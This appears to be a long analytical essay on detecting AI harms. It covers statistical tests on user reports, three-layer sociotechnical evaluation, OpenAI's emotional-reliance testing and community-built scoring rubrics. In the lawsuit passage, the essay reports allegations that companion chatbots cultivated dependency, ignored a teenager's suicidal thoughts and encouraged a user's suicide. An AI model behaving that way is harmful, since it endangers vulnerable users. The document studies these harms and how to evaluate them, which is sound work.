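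An administrator who tests many subgroups is more likely to get a false alarm, so each subgroup has to meet a higher threshold. The correction multiplies the threshold of 20 by the number of subgroups, so the product has to reach 200 with ten subgroups and 580 with 29. Four reports out of ten are then no longer enough. If the same pattern continued to eight out of twenty, the product would be about 486, which is enough for ten subgroups but not quite for 29. When a group really is over-represented, the product grows exponentially as reports come in, so testing 29 subgroups instead of one only about doubles the number of reports needed in this example.

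### What the test assumes about who reports

An alarm shows that a subgroup sends more reports than expected, but its members might complain more readily rather than suffer more harm. To infer harm from the reports, the administrator has to assume a limit on how much the subgroup's readiness to report differs from other people's.

Dai and colleagues estimate a subgroup's minimum risk of harm by assuming a limit on its ratio of reports to actual harms. If that ratio is at most *b* times the average, and the test shows that the subgroup is over-represented in reports by a factor of β, then its risk is at least β/*b* times the average. For example, if no group over-reports by more than 25% and a group sends at least 1.75 times its proportionate share of reports, its risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

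This can change the result in the small case. If members of the subgroup might report twice as readily as the average person, the administrator needs β = 2 for an alarm to be evidence of extra harm. Even with the most favourable fixed stake, which gives multipliers of 2 and 0.75, four reports out of ten now bring the product to only about 3, so the administrator would have to wait for more reports.

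The test also requires the administrator to know each subgroup's share of users. A vaccination programme has these figures, but a chatbot company may not know its users' ages, and an outside organisation almost certainly doesn't. The basic model treats reports as independent draws from a stable pool, although the researchers explain how to relax this assumption.

### Results on vaccines and mortgages

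Dai and colleagues tried the test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They used the real sequence of VAERS reports from 2021 and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β = 2 and a 10% risk of a false alarm, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241 reports. Raising β to 3 delayed the first alarm only to April 5. Later studies confirmed that young men were the most affected.

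This result is impressive for so few reports, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. They kept only reports that mentioned it, and the test wouldn't have identified it as a harm to look for. They note that doctors' case studies might have prompted the search in early 2021. An AI developer would similarly need some other way to notice a new kind of harm, such as reading users' posts, before it could test who suffers from it most.

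The mortgage experiment used 2019 data from three large American lenders. The researchers defined harm as being refused a loan despite a healthy level of debt relative to income, and they compared 115 groups by race, sex and age. No reporting system existed, so they simulated one. The simulations ranged from a most favourable case, in which rejected applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to report, to a least favourable case, in which those with the worst finances were.

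| β | Who reports most | Average reports before the first alarm | True risk of the flagged group (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 |
| 1.2 | Applicants with the worst finances | 403 | 1.65 |
| 1.8 | Applicants with healthy finances | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| 1.8 | Applicants with the worst finances | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The betting test correctly identified groups facing a higher risk, even when most reports came from people the bank had some reason to reject. Misleading reports made the test flag a group sooner, and the group it flagged was somewhat less harmed. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8, which demands stronger evidence, multiplied the number of reports needed by between 11 and 26. The researchers therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which is statistically valid.

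The experiment used computer-generated reports. It shows that the calculation can still work with some kinds of uneven reporting, but not how real applicants would behave, or whether those with the most to complain about would file a report.

### Where reports mislead

Some people don't report because they don't know that AI was involved, don't expect anyone to listen, or fear losing a service they rely on. If the worst-affected group stays silent, the test will miss it and may even flag a less affected group. When two groups suffer equally elevated harm, the test also tends to find the larger one first, and the mortgage study left out groups that made up less than 0.1% of applicants.

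The test can't detect a harm that affects every group equally. If a chatbot flattered all its users, many would report it, but no subgroup would be over-represented among the reports. But groups don't have to be demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest comparing batches of a medicine, and a developer could likewise compare versions of a model if some users still had the older one.

Coordinated campaigns are a more serious problem for a public system. In the small case, three people claiming to belong to the subgroup could set off the alarm by filing the first three reports, since 3.7³ is about 51. With 29 subgroups, five would be enough. A campaign could also hide a real problem by filing reports that claim to come from other groups, since each such report multiplies the product by 0.7. Administrators can ask for transcripts and check a sample of reports, but a genuine transcript may come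 from someone who deliberately provoked the model. Such a transcript proves that the model can misbehave, but not that it does so in ordinary use.

Media attention also distorts the record. One dramatic lawsuit can prompt other people to come forward, which reveals real cases but makes it look as though the harm has suddenly become more common. As Xavier notes, coverage varies a lot between topics and over time, so it is better as an early warning than as a measure of harm. A fall in news stories about chatbot dependence might only mean that editors had lost interest.

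These methods can only detect harms that have already happened. Even the betting test, which gave a quick result on vaccines, required 61 reports of heart inflammation. The World Internet Conference recommends dangerous-capability tests before release for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse.

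## How can evaluations cover more than a model's capabilities?

Unlike user reports, dangerous-capability evaluations can give a warning before a model's release. But they do little to detect emotional dependence, because that is a change in the user. To find it, evaluators have to study people as well as models.

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed a scheme for evaluating more than a model's capabilities. They took their main idea from safety engineering. Engineers used to check each part of a plant separately and judge the whole plant by the combined results. That method suits a fixed industrial process, but it works badly when people and software interact freely.

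### Three layers of testing

The scheme sorts evaluations into three layers according to what they observe.

| Layer | What evaluators observe | Methods | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model's outputs, its training data and its filters | Benchmarks, human ratings of outputs, attempts to make the model fail | Fairly cheap to repeat, but silent on whether anyone comes to harm |
| Human interaction | What people do, believe and feel when they use the system | Behavioural experiments, user research, monitoring of real use | Participants, time, and risks to privacy and welfare |
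| Systemic impact | Effects on institutions, the economy and the environment | Staged releases, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations | Long delays, and many other possible causes for any change |

"Capability" has a wider meaning here than in a dangerous-capability evaluation. It includes both what a model can do at its best and how it tends to behave, such as whether it repeats stereotypes.

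A developer can add layers of evaluation without covering more kinds of harm. A developer that cared only about biological weapons could still use all three layers. Evaluators could check whether the model gives out hazardous information, watch whether people who use it as a laboratory assistant accidentally make something dangerous, and estimate how somebody might distribute a new biological agent.

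Weidinger and colleagues assign the main responsibility for the capability layer to AI developers and for the interaction layer to companies that build applications. Governments and other outside bodies are often best placed to study systemic impact. This division matches each group's expertise, but the outside bodies may depend on the companies for data about how people use their products. OpenAI, which makes both ChatGPT and the models behind it, would be responsible for the first two layers and hold much of the evidence about systemic impact.

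### Emotional reliance in each layer

The group's worked example is misinformation, but the scheme also fits emotional reliance. In the capability layer, evaluators could give the model messages from a user who says they prefer it to people, and grade whether the replies encourage an exclusive attachment. Once the messages and grading rules exist, a developer can rerun the test on every new version of the model. The test doesn't measure how the replies affect the user.

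In the interaction layer, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to a warmer or a more reserved version of a chatbot for several weeks. They could then compare how lonely the two groups feel, how often they see friends, and how they react when the service is down. This takes longer and costs more than reviewing transcripts, but transcripts alone could miss the harm. Weidinger and colleagues mention a hypothesis that isolation from heavy technology use may appear only after frequent exposure, and between sessions.

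Systemic effects could include a whole age group spending less time together, or health services replacing counsellors with chatbots. Evaluators could look for these effects by releasing a product in some regions before others and comparing the regions. An effect too small to notice in any one user might still matter across a population, but it would be hard to separate from the effects of changes in work, housing or social media. People suspected a link between social media and teenagers' eating disorders long before there was good evidence.

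### What a test of interaction needs

In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) focus on the second layer. An "interaction harm", such as dependence or manipulation, develops through repeated exchanges, even if each reply would pass a safety test. The team, which includes a researcher at OpenAI, thinks most current tests miss such harms because the tests examine single replies, assume one kind of user and measure only the model's output.

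Evaluations can cover behaviour over many turns of a conversation, where a harmful pattern can consist of harmless messages. It is kind for a chatbot to tell a lonely user "I'm always here", but if it says this every evening for a month and never asks about anyone else, the pattern is more worrying than any single message. Other behaviour appears only later in a conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which models' expressions of selfhood, emotion and relationship appeared disproportionately in later turns.

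Even a long conversation can't show what happens to someone over months of repeated sessions. Most existing platforms for such studies handle only one session, and following people for longer requires a secure way to link their records across sessions without exposing their private lives.

**Varied users.** Models adapt to who the user appears to be. Researchers have found that models respond more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English, and that their refusals of dangerous requests vary with the user's apparent identity. Their responses may also depend on the user's emotional state and on whether the user treats the chatbot as a friend or a tool. A test of reliance that uses only calm, generic messages could miss how the model responds to somebody who has just lost a partner.

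Evaluations can also measure a model's effects on people. A grader can label a reply empathetic without knowing whether it made anyone dependent. Ibrahim and colleagues want researchers to write down how they suspect a model's behaviour affects a person, then vary the behaviour and measure the effect. Researchers can use questionnaires about feelings or records of what people do, such as whether they follow the model's advice.

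Two of the three main sources of evidence for such a test are chat logs and experiments with volunteers. Chat logs record real use on a huge scale, and one study paired millions of ChatGPT conversations with surveys that followed users over time. But companies own the logs, the contents are private, and a correlation doesn't show that the chatbot caused anything. Experiments can establish a cause, but they are expensive and somewhat artificial, and researchers can't ethically give a depressed teenager the version of a chatbot they suspect is harmful.

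Simulated users, which are language models playing the part of a person, avoid that problem and let evaluators repeat a situation exactly, but they tend to misrepresent marginalised groups. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues considered simulated participants too immature to support responsible decisions, and required human participants for every test in the interaction layer. Ibrahim and colleagues are more willing to use simulations, especially if experiments with people have validated them. A good simulation can show how a model behaves over a long conversation, but measuring the effects on a person, such as losing touch with friends, requires studying people.

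Their most practical idea is to use the expensive studies to justify cheaper tests. If experiments show that a certain behaviour makes people more dependent, developers can test each new model for that behaviour, much as doctors measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. Researchers would have to recheck the link between the behaviour and dependence from time to time, because models and the ways people use them change.

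### Users who are not typical adults

In *The Watchtower Imperative* (October 2026), Williams and Scurrell argued that evaluators test general-purpose AI as if every user were a typical adult, and that tests should vary with the user's stage of life. Both were members of OpenAI's External Red Teaming Network, a group of outside testers.

They propose five factors that affect how readily a system's behaviour turns into injury:

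- how well the person understands what the system is and what it wants from them commercially;
- how easily they can stop using it;
- whether they are still learning a skill that they hand over to it;
- how much damage they have the authority to do by acting on a wrong answer;
- how likely the system is to replace human company.

They then mark which factors are elevated at each of six stages, from early childhood to later adulthood. For 13- to 17-year-olds, the elevated factors are difficulty stopping, skills still being learned, and the replacement of human company. Evaluators should therefore measure how long teenagers take to disengage from a chatbot, how much of their contact is with AI, and how the chatbot responds when they are in distress. Four of the five factors are elevated for people over 65, more than at any other stage, yet almost all rules that protect users by age are about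 children.

Under the scheme, a developer can report the share of combinations of stage and risk that have a test, a baseline and a threshold at which somebody must act. A company that had tested only with working-age adults could no longer claim broad coverage.

Williams and Scurrell claim too much when they trace very different incidents to the same mistake. In one, a finance employee transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. That employee was a working adult, so a test designed for a typical adult should have been adequate. In another, an insurer allegedly used an algorithm to deny care to elderly patients, who were not the algorithm's users. The argument is more convincing for companion chatbots, because the same chatbot may be a pastime for one person and a main relationship for another.

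The paper's table only loosely supports its claim that vulnerability peaks at both ends of life. Children under eight have two elevated factors, the same number as people aged 18 to 25. Counting factors also treats them all as equally serious. The paper does call the factors hypotheses that need testing, and it warns that a difference between today's teenagers and pensioners might come from growing up with different technology rather than from age.

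Applying the scheme to real users would require a company to know or guess their ages and perhaps their mental condition. OpenAI already predicts which users are under 18. An older person might reasonably object to a company inferring that their judgement is declining. Williams and Scurrell's automated tests avoid this problem by using simulated people with a given combination of factors, but their proposal to monitor real users by age group would still require the company to know or guess users' ages.

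### How emotional reliance became a standard test at OpenAI

OpenAI had named emotional reliance as a concern in its GPT-4o documentation in August 2024, and posts about attachment to ChatGPT were already becoming more common on Reddit. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit filed in Florida in October 2024, concerned a fourteen-year-old who had died by suicide that February after using an AI companion. Williams and Scurrell recount allegations that the companion cultivated dependency and ignored the child's suicidal thoughts. In November 2025, CNN reported another couple's claim that ChatGPT had encouraged their adult son to kill himself.

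By then American officials were also involved. The current version of the paper by Ibrahim and colleagues mentions a 2025 Federal Trade Commission inquiry into companion chatbots and a Senate hearing that year on harm from chatbots. After launching GPT-5 that August, OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations and said it was working on its safeguards for long conversations.

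On October 27, 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* announced that the company was adding emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies that don't involve suicide, such as psychosis and mania, to its "standard set of baseline safety testing for future model releases". The baseline tests already covered suicide and self-harm. The additions made a harm that users had described for more than a year part of a developer's routine testing, though the order of events doesn't prove that complaints or lawsuits led to the new tests.

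OpenAI considers use of a model concerning if, for example, the user shows signs of exclusive attachment to it at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened attachment.

Such rare events are hard to count. Suppose that 300 messages in a million show heightened attachment, and that a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 270 messages correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so about four in five flagged messages would be false alarms. OpenAI therefore also tests its models before release on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, which it chose because they were likely to produce bad replies.

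On these conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% for the August version of GPT-5 to 97.6% for the October version, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Unacceptable replies therefore fell by about 95%, and OpenAI estimated that they fell by about 80% in real use. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found that the new model gave 42% fewer undesired answers.

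The three figures come from different conversations and comparisons, so they needn't agree. But OpenAI had said at GPT-5's launch that it was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance, so the clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o should have shown the larger improvement. It showed a smaller one. The clinicians may have applied stricter or different standards than the language model that graded the automated test. Across the mental-health topics, clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of judgements.

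Another possible reason is that OpenAI uses the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance. A high score then shows that the model has learned the guides, which helps users only as far as the guides are right. Weidinger and colleagues warn about this problem in general, and recommend keeping the model's developers away from tests meant to reassure the public.

In the three-layer scheme, the difficult conversations belong to the capability layer, because graders look only at the model's replies. The estimates from real use come closer to the interaction layer. None of the published figures measures whether users became less lonely or saw more of their friends.

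### What the 2026 system cards report

The results are harder to follow in 2026. The main table of difficult prompts in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, has eight categories, including self-harm, hate and gore, but not emotional reliance. OpenAI may not have dropped the subject, since the card has a separate section on mental-health tests in which simulated users challenge the model. The card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) also have such a section.

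Simulated users who respond to the model are a step towards what Ibrahim and colleagues proposed. In the review *GPT 5.5*, thezvi found no improvement in that model's results on mental health, emotional reliance (which the review calls "emotional resilience") or self-harm, and objected that the measures only show whether the model broke OpenAI's policy.

OpenAI has also begun to test behaviour across separate conversations by giving the model a summary of earlier signs of danger. It reported that GPT-5.5 Instant performed 39% better with the summary in cases of suicide and self-harm, and 52% better in cases of harm to others. The same method would suit tests for dependence, which may also be visible only across many conversations.

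OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes emotional reliance among six tests for users under 18. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, on all six, though its largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI also wants the model not to encourage dependency in users of any age. A dedicated test for teenagers partly addresses Williams and Scurrell's concern, though they would also want one for pensioners.

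Outsiders can't use these cards to track emotional reliance from year to year. OpenAI warns that scores in different cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and test conversations change.

### Could a poor result stop a release?

Capability thresholds come with published commitments. Under one such commitment, OpenAI paused work on Astra that lacked the required safeguards. The company has published no comparable rule for emotional reliance, which does not meet its criteria for a tracked risk.

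A bad result could still delay a model. OpenAI says it runs its baseline tests to make sure a model's behaviour "meets our safety bar", which implies that a model could fall short. But the GPT-5.6 card doesn't give a number for the bar, and one result suggests that managers have a good deal of freedom in applying it. The score for avoiding gore fell from 0.800 for GPT-5.5 to between 0.585 and 0.708 for the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI noted the exception and released the models. It might treat a similar fall in the emotional-reliance score more seriously, but it hasn't promised to.

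A fixed pass mark would be difficult to maintain because the conversations are deliberately hard, and OpenAI replaces them with harder ones when models do well. The same model could score 97% this year and 60% next year.

It would be easier to run the old and new models on the same conversations and require the new one to do no worse. With 1,000 conversations and a score of 97%, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so a fall to 94% would probably not be due to chance. A company could commit to fixing such a fall before release or explaining publicly why it went ahead. The rule would catch a model that had become worse at answering lonely users, but not a new product feature that kept them talking longer.

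Somebody would also have to decide how much reliance is acceptable. Weidinger and colleagues think such limits are legitimate only if they come from a suitable process, such as an expert group, a democratic institution or a fair deliberation that includes the people affected. At present OpenAI writes the policy, runs the test and judges the result.

### Slower and noisier tests

Developers can object that studies of people are too slow to guide a release. OpenAI published cards for new models in April, May, July and September 2026, so the company might already have replaced a model by the time a three-month study of volunteers was finished.

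The studies would also need many participants. By the usual formula, researchers need about 1,600 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a small difference in average loneliness (a tenth of a standard deviation). But if a chatbot raised the share of people who become severely isolated from 1% to 1.2%, they would need about 43,000 in each group for the same chance of detecting it. That increase would leave 2,000 more people severely isolated in every million users, but developers are unlikely to run an experiment that large before each release.

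This is a good argument against making every release wait for a long study, but a weaker one against doing such studies at all, because researchers can follow people who use current models and apply what they learn to the quick tests for later ones. Large companies also have enough users to detect rare effects after release, if they are willing to look for them and let others check.

Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that some effects on society can't be observed before release. Developers have more chance to change a technology if they evaluate it early, but later evaluation gives more accurate information. Staged release is a compromise, although it exposes the first users to any problems.

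OpenAI has found a way to narrow part of the gap between tests and real use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took people's past conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model write the final reply. From these replies, it forecast that the rate of unacceptable replies on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. When OpenAI checked the method against GPT-5.5's real behaviour, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

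This method is more realistic than using invented prompts, but the new model writes only the last reply. The earlier conversation was with the old model, so the method can't show how a person would have responded to the new one, let alone how months of using it would change them. It also leaves out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and people who confide in a chatbot may be especially likely to refuse.

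### Whether governance should come first

Another objection is that more elaborate tests leave the wrong people in charge. In *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* (2024), Berman, Cooper and colleagues criticised the lists of social harms on which many evaluations depend. Researchers usually write a separate list for each type of model, such as language models or image generators. Berman and colleagues think this makes the technology look like the main cause of harm and its developers the natural people to deal with it. A list for schools or care homes would direct attention away from the technology and its developers.

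Their first complaint is that social effects depend on the setting, so a general list is always incomplete and its predictions are hard to verify. For example, New York State's Office for the Aging has provided older people with conversational companion devices to reduce isolation. Long daily conversations could help someone who has no visitors but harm someone who stops seeing their friends, even if the transcripts are the same.

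Berman and colleagues also argue that some harms can't be measured on a common scale. Developers can make a model work better in an Indigenous language by collecting more data in that language, but some Māori and Aboriginal Australian communities put control of their cultural knowledge ahead of access to the technology. A performance score can't show whether the extra data was worth taking, and Berman and colleagues think the community should lead that decision. Whoever writes the list of harms has power, because people come to see the listed harms as the ones that matter.

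They therefore want governance to come first. Communities or governments would oversee how organisations use AI, with a right to take part in decisions and hold somebody to account, and would use evaluations as evidence. In a care home, for example, residents and their families might decide whether they want a companion device at all before anyone measures how attached people become to it.

Weidinger and colleagues already accept much of this. They write that evaluation is never neutral and that important choices about values should involve the public, so the disagreement is mostly about what to do first. Berman and colleagues grant that evaluation tools can help the people who govern, but they deliberately leave out practical recommendations. Their approach is also hard to apply to a chatbot that people use alone at home in many countries. No existing body represents all of those users,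 and setting one up could take years.

Developers will release many models in that time, and a crude test of how a model answers lonely users could prevent some harm, provided nobody treats the first version as the final definition of the problem. A future oversight body would need such measurements too. If it inherited only the companies' tests, it would also inherit their idea of healthy use, which is a good reason to involve users before the tests become standard.

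## How is a community's concern turned into a test?

To involve users before tests of healthy chatbot use become standard, evaluators need a way to turn what users say into something they can score. A user might complain that a chatbot has taken over their evenings, and developers may well believe it, but nobody can test a new model with the complaint alone.

### From a complaint to a score

Social scientists have a similar problem when they try to measure job satisfaction or political ideology. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, use a procedure that the social scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier set out in 2001. It separates arguments about what to measure from the technical work of measuring it. For the complaint about evenings, the steps might go like this:

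1. **Start with the concern** as people express it. Several users say that a chatbot has taken over their evenings.
2. **Agree on a definition of the construct**, the abstract thing the test should measure. The users might settle on "talking to the chatbot for longer than one meant to, and seeing other people less as a result". Someone who enjoys long conversations and has no wish to stop now falls outside the test.
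3. **Build an instrument**, such as a questionnaire or a rubric (a written set of criteria for scoring outputs). One criterion might be that the chatbot lets users go when they say goodnight.
4. **Apply the instrument** to a model's outputs to get scores.
5. **Check that the scores mean what people intended.** If users of a high-scoring chatbot still can't stop, the rubric or the definition is wrong, and the evaluators have to go back.

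Evaluators also have to specify the product, its users and what they are using it for. Johnson and colleagues asked blind participants to imagine a media company choosing pictures for people's slides, and Indian participants to imagine a tourism advertisement. A picture that is good enough for a slide might be embarrassing in an advertisement, so the same people could write different criteria for each.

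People without technical training can contribute most at the second step, because they don't need to know how the instrument will work to argue about what it should measure. Evaluators more often bring them in at the fourth step, to rate outputs. Someone who only labels replies "empathetic" or "not empathetic" has no way to say that empathy is the wrong thing to measure.

Four studies from 2026 gave affected people different amounts of control:

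| Step | Pictures of cultural objects | Pictures of disabled people | Credit ratings | Classroom talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the topic | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |
| Defining the construct | Participants propose features, researchers select | Disability organisations | Each participant | Adult experts |
| Building the instrument | Researchers | Researchers, from one community lead's ratings | Participants, with researchers' help | Researchers |
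| Scoring | A researcher and an AI model | An AI model | Software and researchers | An AI model |
| Checking the scores | Researchers, against participants' ratings | Researchers, against the lead's new ratings | Participants see the results | Adult experts, then four students |

### A rubric for a guide cane

Johnson and colleagues wanted to measure "cultural appropriateness", roughly whether an AI-generated picture shows an object as the people it belongs to would want. They held online workshops with ten blind or partially sighted people in the United Kingdom and with nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, two states in southern India. The researchers, some of whom belong to these communities, chose six objects, including the guide cane, which a blind person holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles.

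Participants heard a description of each picture, usually with a sighted friend or relative beside them, and said whether the company could show it and why. They imagined how they would hold the cane. They complained that some canes looked like walking sticks, which are mostly for sighted people, and were disappointed that these pictures showed nothing distinctive about blind people's lives.

The researchers sorted these comments into visible features and the reasons for them. They dropped features that participants disagreed about or thought minor, and grouped the remaining seven under two themes. The first theme is that a blind person must be able to use the cane. It must be shaped like a long stick, with some white on it and a tip at the bottom, and it mustn't be deformed or have a curved handle. The second is that nobody should confuse it with an object used mainly by sighted people,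 which rules out wooden walking sticks and decorative stripes like those on a candy cane. A picture scores 1 if it meets all seven criteria and 0 otherwise.

One of the workshop pictures showed a white plastic cane with a straight body, a rubber tip, a band of red tape and a curved grip. Going by its description, the cane meets every criterion except the handle criterion, so it scores 0. A similar cane with a straight black grip would score 1.

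The rubric agreed with the majority of participants on nine of the ten workshop pictures of canes. It accepted the other picture, which most participants rejected. This is a weak check, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, because the rubric came from the participants' comments on those same pictures. Agreement can also be misleadingly high when most pictures are bad. For the mridangam, a south Indian drum, the rubric agreed with the majority on 14 of 16 pictures simply because it rejected all 16.

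### How well the automated judge did

A developer with thousands of pictures to check would want software to apply the rubric. Johnson and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each picture with the criteria and themes, and asked it to mark every criterion 1 or 0. They tested it on 50 new pictures of canes from five image generators. The researcher who had run the workshops scored the same pictures by hand and accepted 40%, while GPT-4o accepted 44%. Their overall verdicts matched on 84% of the pictures.

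The results for individual criteria are less reassuring:

| Fault | Pictures with the fault, according to the researcher | Share of these that GPT-4o caught |
|---|---|---|
| Deformed cane | 18% | 11% |
| Curved handle | 42% | 72% |
| Not shaped like a long stick | 32% | 44% |
| No white sections | 0% | – |
| No tip | 6% | 33% |
| Wooden walking stick | 0% | – |
| Decorative stripes | 20% | 84% |

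GPT-4o missed almost all the deformed canes but still rejected 83% of the bad pictures, presumably because many of the deformed canes also had a curved handle or another fault that it detected. A developer who relied on its marks would conclude that deformity was hardly a problem. Because none of the new pictures showed a wooden walking stick, the test doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have detected the confusion that participants had complained about.

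The judge, GPT-4o, also did best on the cane. On the other five objects it agreed with the researchers on 78–88% of pictures, but the researchers found hardly any pictures of these objects acceptable. A judge that rejected every picture would have agreed with them at least as often on each of the five. For example, the researchers rejected all 50 pictures of the chundan vallam, a racing boat from Kerala, and GPT-4o agreed on 83%.

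The written criteria were partly to blame, because they left out what people in the workshops knew the words were supposed to mean. A second researcher, who hadn't met the participants, applied the cane rubric by hand and agreed with the first on only 64% of verdicts, a lower rate than GPT-4o's. The second researcher had taken "sections that are a white color" to mean at least two white sections. Another criterion said that a Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, must not have "heavy embellishments". Workshop participants liked a patterned gold border and objected only to extra decoration on the body of the saree, but a scorer who hadn't been there took the rule to forbid all embellishment.

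The yes-or-no rules also left out some of what participants wanted. A braille notetaker, a device for reading and writing braille, can have either a standard keyboard or a braille one. The blind participants consistently preferred pictures with a braille keyboard, partly because such pictures support their campaign for investment in accessible technology, but the final rubric accepts either keyboard.

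GPT-4o can write a rubric in seconds, and its rubric for the Kasavu saree was similar to the one workshop participants wrote. But its rubric for the braille notetaker required a screen, which would be useless to a blind person. Workshops seem most useful for things that models have little information about, and for choices such as the keyboard, where several pictures are accurate and the question is which one people want.

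### Ratings instead of a checklist

A picture with one small fault fails the cane rubric, however good the rest of it is. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) avoided this by using a single overall rating. The researchers worked with three disability organisations: one for people with vision impairments and one for people of short stature, both in Kenya, and one for people with dwarfism in the United States.

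Each organisation had already defined how it wanted its members to appear by collecting 400 photographs, sorting them into themes and describing what mattered in each. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments began with a workshop for 16 people, then visited schools and consulted more than 50 others over three months. A designated lead from each organisation then rated AI-generated pictures from 1 to 5. The researchers aimed for 300 ratings per organisation and trained a small AI model called a "community scorer" to predict the ratings.

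These leads supplied labels, but they had more authority than annotators usually have because they had first spent months helping their communities agree on what good representation meant. Their judgements could also be more flexible than a checklist. The Kenyan lead would give a high rating to a respectful picture of a blind learner using a braille device in a Kenyan classroom with sighted classmates, even if the device was drawn imperfectly. Under the British rubric for notetakers, an impossible arrangement of braille dots is enough to fail a picture. Because that rubric measures whether the object is right, and the Kenyan lead was judging how the picture portrays people's lives, a developer who applied the rubric in Kenya might throw away some of the pictures the lead liked best.

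The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare the scorers with the leads' ratings of new pictures. Tau is the share of picture pairs that the scorer and the lead put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.22 for the Kenyan vision-impairment organisation, 0.35 for the Kenyan short-stature organisation and 0.50 for the American one. Leaving ties aside, the scorers put about 61%, 68% and 75% of pairs in the same order as the leads, compared with 50% expected by chance.

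The same model without this training did no better than chance, so the trained model clearly learned from the ratings. The best existing automated measure scored 0.15, 0.20 and 0.34. The community scorers did better each time, but the differences weren't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for three comparisons.

People change their minds, so it isn't realistic to expect a scorer to agree with them perfectly. One lead re-rated some pictures after six months, and agreement with the earlier ratings was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some ratings fell because the lead now noticed faults such as a blindfold on a blind person. The scorer's agreement with the same lead was only 0.24, so human inconsistency explains only part of its errors.

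Used as a filter, the scorers let through 20–50% of the pictures that the leads had rated badly and 69–90% of those they had rated well. That would improve what users see, but plenty of bad pictures would still reach them. A score also doesn't show what is wrong with a picture, so a developer who sees a 2 out of 5 doesn't know whether to fix the cane or the classroom.

### Members of the public write the formulas

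Researchers built the instrument in both picture studies, but in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people with no AI training built their own. The researchers showed each participant a simple model that rates people's credit as good or bad from 20 features, such as savings, age and job. Participants said in their own words what fairness meant to them, then saw explanations of eight standard fairness metrics. With the researchers' help, they used an interactive tool to turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check. Sessions averaged about 95 minutes.

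The participants produced 47 criteria, and only 15 of them applied a standard metric unchanged. One of these protected unskilled workers:

P(rated good | good credit, unskilled) = P(rated good | good credit, other jobs).

Under this criterion, unskilled workers who are actually creditworthy should be as likely to get a good rating as other creditworthy people. Each participant also decided how far the model could depart from perfect fairness, and most chose a limit between 0 and 20%. If the model gave good ratings to 80% of creditworthy unskilled workers and 88% of other creditworthy people, the gap of eight percentage points would pass with a limit of ten points but fail with a limit of five.

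Experts who test credit models usually check age, gender and sometimes foreign-worker status. Of the participants' 15 criteria that used standard metrics, 13 concerned features without legal protection, such as job type. Experience affected some of their choices. One participant had been refused before for being an immigrant and wanted protection against bias based on nationality or race.

The largest group, 18 criteria, was about how the model reaches its decisions. Ten of these prohibited using certain features, and others allowed a feature as long as it had no influence. In the simple model that Luo and colleagues used, a feature with zero weight has no effect on the rating, so the two rules are equivalent once the model is trained. But one participant who wanted to exclude gender also asked why a lender needed to collect such data. The formula can't express that objection, because a lender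 could satisfy the formula and still ask every applicant's gender.

A rule against using gender may also fail to achieve what people want. If men and women tend to differ in job or savings, a model can still treat them differently without data on gender. A participant who cares about equal results needs a second criterion that compares results for men and women, which requires recording gender.

The researchers had a good deal of influence over the formulas. Their tool couldn't handle criteria based on the model's error rate or rules that excluded features, so they coded these by hand while the participants waited. Participants reviewed and confirmed how the researchers had structured these ideas, which gives some protection against misunderstanding. The standard metrics participants saw beforehand may also have influenced what they wrote, although the researchers presented the metrics only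 as examples.

The study ends with 18 personal tests of fairness. A lender that wanted a single verdict on its model would still have to decide what to do if the model passed some tests and failed others.

### A good score on the wrong definition

Evaluators usually check an automated measure by comparing it with expert labels. *When Youth Enter The Chat* (Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues, 2026) shows how a measure can agree well with those labels even when the people it describes dispute what it means.

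The researchers used GPT-5.1 to classify what students say while they work together on maths problems. Adult experts had defined the categories, and six current or former educators labelled five transcripts containing 41,196 utterances. GPT-5.1 found 92% of the utterances that the educators had labelled "off-task" (recall), and the educators agreed with 73% of the off-task labels it gave (precision). Combining the two measures gives an F1 score of 0.817.

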